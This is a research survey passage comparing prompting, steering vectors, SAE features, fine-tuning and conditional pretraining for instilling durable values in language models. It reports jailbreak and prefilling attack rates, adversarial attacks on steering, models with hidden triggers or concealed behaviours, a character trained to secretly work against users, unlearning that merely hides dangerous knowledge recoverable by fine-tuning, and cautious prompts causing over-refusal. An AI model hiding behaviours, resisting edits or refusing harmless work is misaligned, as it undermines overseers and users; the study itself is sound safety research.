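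In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) conclude that Astra's edit is a special case of context-dependent steering. The edit pushes along a fixed direction by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations. They improved it by training the part that sets the amount and keeping the direction fixed. Barry calculated the amounts with linear programming, a standard optimization method, and needed to change only an eighth as many weights.

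| Edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Barry's, with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Barry's, with a direction from Qwen's own answers | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

*These are Barry's measurements, which differ slightly from those of Takehi and colleagues.*

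Wang, Hsu and colleagues found that a direction built from short synthetic texts worked substantially better than one built from Qwen's own answers. The advantage is small in Barry's table, perhaps because Barry chose new units and amounts for each direction.

The edit removed an obstacle but didn't add mathematical ability, as Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*. Astra raised the score of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited Qwen scored 44–52% with its long reasoning mode off, as it is by default. Astra had only one attempt at each computing budget. With half the final budget, its edit reached only 14.1% on MATH-500, so a second attempt might have produced a quite different result.

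Barry's method could be adapted to a moral edit. It looks for the smallest set of amounts that pushes strongly on looping tokens and barely at all on productive ones. For an edit to care, the two groups could be tokens from situations where someone's welfare is at stake and tokens from ordinary text. Those groups would be harder to label than loops. The edit would also be more likely to help a model that recognizes suffering but gives it too little weight than one that doesn't recognize it.

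Another method takes the direction from training. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning two copies of a model, one to show a behaviour and one to show its opposite. If their weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the edited model is

θ′ = θ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

Changes that both copies share cancel out, as in a difference in means. The researchers used this method to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment. Because the edit changes whole matrices, its effect on the residual stream can vary with the context.

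### Using internal directions during training

A direction can also help control what a model learns from fine-tuning. The first method, preventative steering, uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is a difference-in-means vector for a character trait, taken at the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Software can build one from only a written description of the trait.

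Preventative steering adds the vector v for an unwanted trait while the model is being fine-tuned, then removes it after training. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to move towards it to fit the data. In a simple case, suppose fitting the data requires a shift of s along v, and the vector supplies α. The weights then shift by only s − α. If s = 5 and α = 3, a shift of 2 towards the trait remains after the vector is removed. If α = 7, the model ends up shifted by 2 in the opposite direction. Real training can fit data in many other ways, so the cancellation won't be this exact.

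The second method, concept ablation fine-tuning, instead removes the residual stream's component along the unwanted directions during training, so later layers can't use the concept. In the backward pass, it removes the same component from the gradients used to update the weights, so earlier layers get no signal to strengthen the concept at that point.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared both methods in nine set-ups with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training data in each set-up showed a trait to keep and another to suppress. In one, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on dangerous extreme-sports advice translated into French. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

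On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting were the two best existing methods. Inoculation prompting tells the model to misbehave during training and drops the instruction afterwards. Concept ablation did worse. Results varied greatly between set-ups. For the four that involved misalignment, the researchers reported the best result from up to three persona vectors, which probably makes preventative steering look slightly better than it is.

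Riché and colleagues also tried three traits that prompts could not reliably bring out. Preventative steering suppressed two of them, a new cipher and hate speech, but not sycophancy in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. In general, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly also kept less of the desired one. That loss was the main side effect they measured. It is a narrower measure than a general capability test, so a method that keeps most of the desired trait could still lower exam scores.

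Their own method replaces the vector with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach it, keep it fixed while the model learns the task, and then discard it. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering but kept less of the desired ones, and the confidence intervals were wide. A random adapter of the same size worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which supports the idea that the temporary addition has to supply the trait itself.

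None of the nine set-ups involved a moral theory or a moral foundation, but these methods could protect a value during unrelated training. For example, a developer fine-tuning a model on ruthless negotiations could add a vector for indifference to others during training and remove it afterwards. They could also train the model on caring answers while adding a vector for preachiness, so that it doesn't also learn to lecture.

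Both uses need vectors that separate the traits. Suppose a researcher removes a utilitarian direction while training a model on Kantian answers. If the cosine between the two theory vectors is c, the share of the Kantian vector's squared length that survives is

1 − c²

Xu and Sun's vectors for utilitarianism and Kantian ethics had a cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. Removing the utilitarian direction would therefore leave 19% of the Kantian vector's squared length, so training a model to remove the utilitarian direction would also remove most of the Kantian one.

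### Fine-tuning can reuse what is already there

Ordinary fine-tuning may resemble steering more than one might expect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons in open models. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward network, like those that Astra edited. It always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation, so Shone and Dunlap call it a "context-gated steering vector". Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and it didn't need a dictionary or labelled examples.

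This only helps if a neuron's output has a stable meaning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The texts that activate a neuron can still be a misleading guide to what it outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of what activates it omits the name.

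Shone and Dunlap then compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models included some with hidden triggers and some with emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. OpenAI had similarly found that training GPT-4o on bad advice strengthens a character the model had already learned. A fine-tuned trait can therefore consist largely of existing functions used in new circumstances. But these models had learned fairly narrow behaviours, and longer, more varied training might create new functions.

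In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied why a model's verdict changes when someone describes the same event in a different moral frame. A linear method could read the framing from the pretrained model's activations, but the framing had no causal effect on the model's judgment. After instruction tuning, the same representation did affect the judgment, and its alignment with the directions that determine the verdict was 8.4 times as large. A moral edit might therefore need to change the connection between a concept and a verdict, since strengthening the concept alone could have little effect.

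### What unlearning suggests about lasting values

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. It is a useful test of how deep an edit goes because factual questions have right answers. Shone and Dunlap examined published models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), describes a test of 23 models after unlearning, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities of the full answers instead. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In several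 models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

The ranking test could overstate how much knowledge remains, because some right answers may sound more plausible than the alternatives. Plausibility is a harder way to explain the results of another experiment. In models trained with two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the weight changes acted much like a steering vector that switches on for one topic, shifting the activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

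Other methods, including gradient ascent (training the model to make its old answers less likely), took effect nearer the output. The right answer seemed to form partway through the layers and disappear near the end. Some neurons that were active on all text had become 3 to 50 times as active, and with one method, hundreds of times as active.

Feature steering has not clearly been better than fine-tuning at unlearning. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, summarizes a study in which changing a single biology-related SAE feature made a model fail some questions about dangerous biology, with few side effects in other subjects. Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to set them to negative values. Editing several features at once removed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

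Researchers could use similar tests for values, although there is no right answer to recover. After a permanent edit towards care, they could remove the average difference between the edited and original activations, or restore the neurons that changed most. If the old judgments came back, the edit would amount to a steering vector stored in the weights. This would matter less for values than for dangerous knowledge. A model that reliably acts with care may be good enough even if its old tendencies remain, unless an unusual prompt or later training can bring them back.

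### Surviving later training

For a stored bias, the effect of one later training step is simple to write down. If g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the bias and η is the learning rate, plain gradient descent changes the bias along v (taken to have length 1) by

−η(g · v)

If the edit doesn't affect how well the model predicts the new data, g · v is close to zero and the bias hardly changes. If the edit makes the new data less likely, training gradually weakens the edit. Freezing the bias offers limited protection, because other weights can learn to cancel its effect.

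Evidence from unlearning suggests that hidden behaviour can return quickly. According to 凤凰网, Deeb and Roger simulated an attacker who knew some of the facts a model was supposed to have forgotten by fine-tuning the model on those facts. When they tested it on other facts of the same kind, which it could not have inferred from the first ones, accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, so training on some of the facts had apparently restored access to the rest.

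A moral version of this experiment would start with a stored vector that changes a model's judgments on several unrelated topics. Researchers would fine-tune the model on a few of its old judgments about one topic, such as medical dilemmas, and test it on the others, such as promises and loyalty to friends. If the old judgments returned on those topics too, the edit had probably only suppressed them. As a control, researchers would give the same fine-tuning to a model that never held the old judgments, because some of the change would be ordinary generalization from the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning the edited model on neutral data instead, such as programming exercises, would show whether the edit also fades when nothing in the training opposes it.

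## Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared

Storing an edit in the weights only makes sense if it works at least as well as a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning. Xu and Sun, and Andersen and Dichas, found that prompting worked much better than moral steering, but neither pair fine-tuned a model on the same task. The studies that directly compare all three methods cover topics, safety and personality.

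### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each method makes a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated requests. The tests used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. The concepts came from automatic labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods learned each concept from up to 144 examples. Half were answers that GPT-4o mini had written to include the concept, and half were the model's ordinary answers.

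A judge model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), responding to the request (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

or zero if any of the three is zero. Two answers from a later study with the same scoring show the effect. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. It got 2, 2 and 1, which gives 1.5. Asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China described Beijing. It got 2, 0 and 1, which gives 0, although the ordinary average would be 1. A method therefore can't do well by forcing the concept into every answer at the expense of the request.

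Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features scored below simple difference-in-means vectors. One activation method, ReFT-r1, came close to fine-tuning. It trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the example answers. The lower scores for steering therefore seem to depend partly on how researchers find a direction, not only on the limits of adding one to the residual stream.

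The benchmark does not measure whether a moral edit is specific. A fairness vector that also made the model talk about loyalty would score just as well, as long as the model's answers stayed relevant and fluent. This matters particularly for ReFT-r1, because Abootorabi and colleagues found that optimized vectors had less orderly side effects on other values than averaged vectors did. The benchmark also tests whether a model mentions a topic, which is a simpler task than weighing one value against another.

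### What the replies changed

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs steer well if researchers select features by their output score, whereas the AxBench labels describe the text that activates a feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen went further and replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including law and politics, where users tag each post by topic. Their procedure for Gemma-2-9B has four steps:

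1. For each SAE feature, measure the share of a post's tokens on which it fires, and predict a given tag if that share is above a threshold.
2. Score how well the predictions match the real tags, with a heavy penalty for firing on posts without the tag. Ignore tags with too few posts.
3. Drop features with a low output score.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

On several forums, the chosen features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Prompting still scored higher overall. The features nearly matched it on the concept score, so most of the difference was in relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a controlled form of damage to the model and recommend it for research more than for products.

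Their results only partly support Arad and colleagues' explanation. Leaving out the output score or using a less sparse SAE made little difference. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their old automatic labels. Choosing features that closely match a human tag may therefore select many of the same features as the output score would.

The comparison with LoRA is weak for two reasons. First, Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the new tags, so its score comes from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels, which suggests that the tags are easier, and LoRA might have improved too. Second, they report the best 50 matches per forum, whereas AxBench sampled concepts without checking that the features fitted them. The results show rough parity with one baseline under favourable conditions, which is weaker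 than the title's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with its SAE.

The role of steering strength is unclear. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature and say that AxBench used one strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues describe sampling ten instructions for each concept, choosing the best strength on half of them and scoring the other half, which sounds as if AxBench also chose a separate strength for each concept. If so, Jørgensen and Hansen's study differs mainly in using more data to choose the strength.

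This procedure has a more basic limitation for moral edits because it starts with the features and looks for tags that fit them. Someone who wants to change how a model treats loyalty starts with the value, and there may be no matching feature. Yu and colleagues found no confident label for any of their ten loyalty features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Combining many SAE features may improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* compares dense vectors with vectors built from large groups of SAE features in the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

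| Success rate | Unsteered | Difference in means | Best SAE combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 62.8% | 67.9% | 85.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2% | 45.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5% | 70.8% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5% | 42.5% | 50.5% |

On a third task, which involves conflicting knowledge, the two methods performed about equally well in Gemma. The last column shows the best of eight SAE variants, so it somewhat overstates how well the SAE method works. The SAE vectors also need labelled examples, just as dense vectors do, and it is hard to say what a sum of hundreds of features represents. The results show that an SAE can improve a steering vector, but not that a single labelled feature is a good way to steer a model. The comparison does not include prompting or fine-tuning.

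### The same harmlessness data used for steering and training

AxBench compares fine-tuning and steering methods trained on much the same examples, but its targets are topics. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for safety, using an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and pairs of good and bad answers to harmful requests. They built difference-in-means vectors from these pairs and added them at every token in layers 2 to 22.

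They used the same pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β(g − b))

where g and b are the changes in the log-probability of the good and bad answers since training began, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. The steering vector uses only the average difference between the answers, while DPO can adjust the model to each pair.

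The trained weights can also respond to context. The smallest kind of LoRA adapter, which Stickland and colleagues also tried, changes a layer's output from Wx to

Wx + (a · x)b

where x is the layer's input and a and b are learned vectors. This amounts to a steering vector b whose strength depends on the input, much like GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefilling attacks | MT-Bench |
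|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Dense vector, medium strength | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Dense vector, highest strength | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| DPO | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Cautious system prompt, version 1 | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Cautious system prompt, version 2 | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |

*A prefilling attack writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. MT-Bench scores helpfulness in conversation out of 10.*

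DPO reduced jailbreaks more than steering did and lowered helpfulness by only 0.1 points, compared with almost 2 points for the strongest steering. Steering looks slightly better against prefilling, but the difference is only two requests out of 50. Half of DPO's training examples were ordinary conversations with answers from GPT-4, which would help to preserve helpfulness and gave it an advantage over the steering vector, which had no equivalent data.

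The system prompts did worst on helpfulness because they made the model refuse many harmless requests. They also barely reduced the success of prefilling attacks. Prompting's lead in AxBench therefore doesn't extend to every task, especially when the prompt asks for general caution. Steering also beat prompting at reducing sycophancy. When the user suggested a random answer to a factual question, a steering vector made the model resist the suggestion more than an instruction to ignore it did.

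Stickland and colleagues then trained the model to tolerate steering with a method called KL-then-steer. It applies random steering vectors during training and penalizes differences between the steered and original models' word probabilities on ordinary requests. At the highest steering strength, the trained model scored 5.17 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.67 without this training, and attack success rates were the same. Merging in the DPO weights and adding a weak vector gave attack success rates of 13.5% for jailbreaks and 76% for prefilling, with an MT-Bench score of 6.30. These results are close to those of DPO alone, and the researchers conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning but not a replacement for it.

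### Does steering or fine-tuning make models more honest?

The evidence on honesty is more disputed. Herbster and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by Rowan Wang and colleagues, who found that steering brings out honesty only weakly and that fine-tuning does better. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of that work, reports that general honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65% across five settings in which models say things they believe to be false. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* adds that simple prompting also worked better than steering vectors.

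Herbster and colleagues attribute the weak steering result largely to the data used to build the vectors and the choice of layer. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, their best method cut dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B by 60%, compared with the 15% Wang and colleagues had achieved by steering. The mirror method, which reduces capability much less, cut them by 47%.

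These figures show that better steering is possible, but not that it beats fine-tuning. The comparison spans papers that used different vectors and set-ups, and Herbster and colleagues did not fine-tune a model for honesty. A fair test would fine-tune Llama-3.3-70B on the 50 scenarios used to make their vector, then compare the steered and fine-tuned models on MASK and MMLU.

Few studies test whether a steering vector still works after later training. In one test, fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice had lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. An honesty vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. Honesty steering also worked on models trained to hide a particular behaviour. An investigating agent that used it as a tool uncovered the hidden behaviour in 80% to 90% of cases, roughly twice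 the rate of an earlier honesty-steering tool on the same models.

The honesty direction therefore kept its meaning through several kinds of fine-tuning. However, none of that training tried to remove it, and moral directions may be less stable. Assistant training changed how distinct the moral foundations were in the models Yu and colleagues studied.

### Trained characters under pressure

A developer who wants a model to always hold certain values would probably train them into its character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with system prompts and dense vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained eleven characters. Most are defined by a style, such as sarcasm or poetic language, but one has a deep love for all living beings, another puts human flourishing first, and a third secretly works against the user.

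For each character, the researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in that character, and the researchers used DPO to train the small model to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these texts.

To test the result, the researchers asked 500 new questions, adding one of eight instructions to stop playing the character, such as to ignore any role-play and answer in line with its real identity. A classifier then tried to identify which character had written each answer. Models often dropped prompted characters and answered as the usual helpful assistant. Steered characters persisted much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the easiest to recognize on average across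 the three models.

This test favours training in one respect. A prompted model can reasonably obey the user by dropping the character, but a trained model has no other character to go back to, so it can follow the same instruction and keep its new manner. The experiment therefore shows that training changed the model's default behaviour, which matters for lasting values, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to a determined attack.

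In another test, the original model answered a question, and the trained model had to continue when the user asked for more. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the second stage of training, which used the self-written texts, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen. The second stage therefore helped the models stay in character after a first answer that didn't fit the character.

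An LLM judge also rated the trained models more coherent than steered models in 78% to 94% of comparisons. Against prompted models, the trained models won 89% of comparisons in Llama and 93% in Qwen, but only 57% in Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also generated the answers used for training, so it may have been biased toward text that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that human raters would be a better check.

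They report little or no loss of capability, except in the harmful character. This broadly holds for MMLU, where the two caring characters lost 2 to 3 points in Llama, about 1 in Gemma and none in Qwen. But in Qwen both characters lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. That drop is around four times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be noise. The same models gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande.

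The main gap for this report is that the tests measure manner more than moral judgment. When the researchers asked Llama where to buy steroids, the original model and five trained versions all declined, each in its own tone. In a separate test, the models chose which of two traits to express. Training in the loving character raised the average correlation between three models' rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87. Training also weakened traits opposed to the intended ones, although the written statements described only desired behaviour. These are broad changes in personality, but they don't show whether a loving model would weigh a stranger's interests differently in a dilemma.

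### Building the control into pretraining

Prompts are vulnerable partly because the developer's instructions and the attacker's text reach the model through the same input. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the two from the start of training. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has an extra input that describes the upcoming text in SAE features. The part of the model that writes text can read this input but can't change it directly.

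An ordinary model has to infer from the text what kind of passage it is writing. If z is a property of the passage, such as whether it is compassionate, then

p(next word | text) = Σ p(next word | text, z) × p(z | text)

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Suppose a kind word has a probability of 0.6 in a compassionate passage and 0.1 in any other. If the text makes compassion 90% likely, the kind word has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. An attacker who adds enough cold text to lower the 90% to 20% reduces the probability to 0.20. If the separate input fixes z as compassionate, it stays at 0.6 unless the added text changes what a compassionate passage would say next.

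To supply the descriptions, Castillo and colleagues ran the training text through Gemma-3-4B and an SAE, then grouped 7,208 of the SAE's features into 844 units. Mancelle learned to write passages that activated the given units. This should reduce the mismatch that Arad and colleagues found, because the training ties the text that activates a feature to the text the feature produces. But a unit for cruelty could still fire on both condemnations of cruelty and text that presents it as enjoyable.

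Without steering, Mancelle predicts the units for its next passage and uses them. Steering shifts these predictions towards a target computed from either AxBench's example answers or a one-sentence description.

The researchers then attacked 50 AxBench concepts by adding to the user's request. One attack added text that a language model improved over eight rounds. Another added text written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. A third added soft prompts, which are optimized vectors used in place of words and are stronger than anything a user could type. The table shows how much of the original concept score remained.

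| Model and control | Fine-tuned on steered conversations | Eight-round attack | Soft prompts | Concepts broken by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, from examples | Yes | 92% | 81–91% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, from a sentence | Yes | 88% | 81–92% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia-2.8B, instruction in the prompt | Yes | 85% | 33–42% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, list of units in the prompt | Yes | 73% | 33–42% | 11 of 33 |
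| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompt | No | 26% | about half or less | – |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompt | No | 19% | about half or less | – |

*The range for the two Pythia models covers both of them and two kinds of soft prompt.*

The contrast between 92% and 26% exaggerates the benefit of the new design. Qwen and SmolLM3 had only their developers' general instruction training, while Mancelle was also trained on conversations that demonstrate steering. Pythia-2.8B with the same extra fine-tuning kept 85% of its score under the eight-round attack, so ordinary fine-tuning may account for most of the difference in that test. The designs differ much more clearly under the stronger attacks. The researchers also trained a 400-million-parameter version and an ordinary model of similar size on the same data. After the attacks, the concept score was 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 with the separate input and at most 0.83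 without it.

Castillo and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate LoRA adapter for each concept in the baseline models. These adapters steered well but were among the least robust methods, whereas the characters that Maiya and colleagues trained were durable. Each adapter learned one topic from a small set of examples, while each character came from thousands of texts about the model itself. The attackers in Castillo and colleagues' study also revised their text after seeing the model's answers, while Maiya and colleagues used eight fixed instructions. The durability of fine-tuning probably depends on both the amount and the kind of training.

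The protection covers only attacks through the input. When the researchers added a vector to Mancelle's residual stream, its steering weakened about as much as steering by other methods did. Mancelle is also less capable, scoring 35.0% on MMLU compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to training on repeated data. Qwen had seen over 20 times as much text. The design requires a new pretraining run, so the same method cannot add the separate input to an existing model.

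### The methods side by side

The table uses results on moral edits where they exist, and otherwise results on safety, honesty, topics and personality. Because the cells come from different models and tests, small differences between columns mean little.

| | Prompting | Dense vector | SAE features | Fine-tuning | Conditional pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A sentence or paragraph | Usually 50 to a few hundred examples | A trained SAE, plus text for choosing features | About 100 examples for a topic, over 10,000 texts for a character | A full pretraining run, then one sentence per concept |
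| Reversibility | Delete the prompt | Switch it off | Switch it off | Remove the adapter, if kept separate | Change the signal |
| Specificity | High for ethical theories, low for broad personas | Very low for ethical theories | Wide side effects on political values | Often broad, including opposed traits | **No direct evidence** |
| Capability cost | Usually small, but cautious prompts can cause many refusals | Mostly under 1 MMLU point at low doses, up to 16 at high ones | 0 to 3.5 MMLU points at low doses, over 30 at a strong clamp | Small on most tests, with some larger losses | 3.6 MMLU points below a similar model |
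| New wording | **No direct evidence** | **No direct evidence on moral dilemmas**, mixed results elsewhere | Partly held on eight new prompts | **No direct evidence** | **No direct evidence** |
| Attack | Weak | Good against fixed hostile prompts | Varies with the attack | Good for characters, weak for single topics | Good against text, weaker against internal edits |
| Later training | **No direct evidence** | One honesty vector still worked | **No direct evidence** | Narrow misbehaviour can fade within 35 steps | **No direct evidence** |

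The row on new wording covers tests that reword a request without changing its meaning. Most of these methods have worked on new questions, which is a different test.

The row on later training combines two different effects, because later training can change how a model responds to a prompt or vector but can erase a fine-tuned value altogether. The 35 steps come from OpenAI's repair of misaligned GPT-4o, and later experiments found that the misbehaviour could still return under unusual prompts. There is no matching test for a trained moral character. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, since Maiya and colleagues have released the models and data for their loving and flourishing characters. Researchers could fine-tune those models on ordinary programming or customer-service data, then repeat the character tests and add a set of moral dilemmas.
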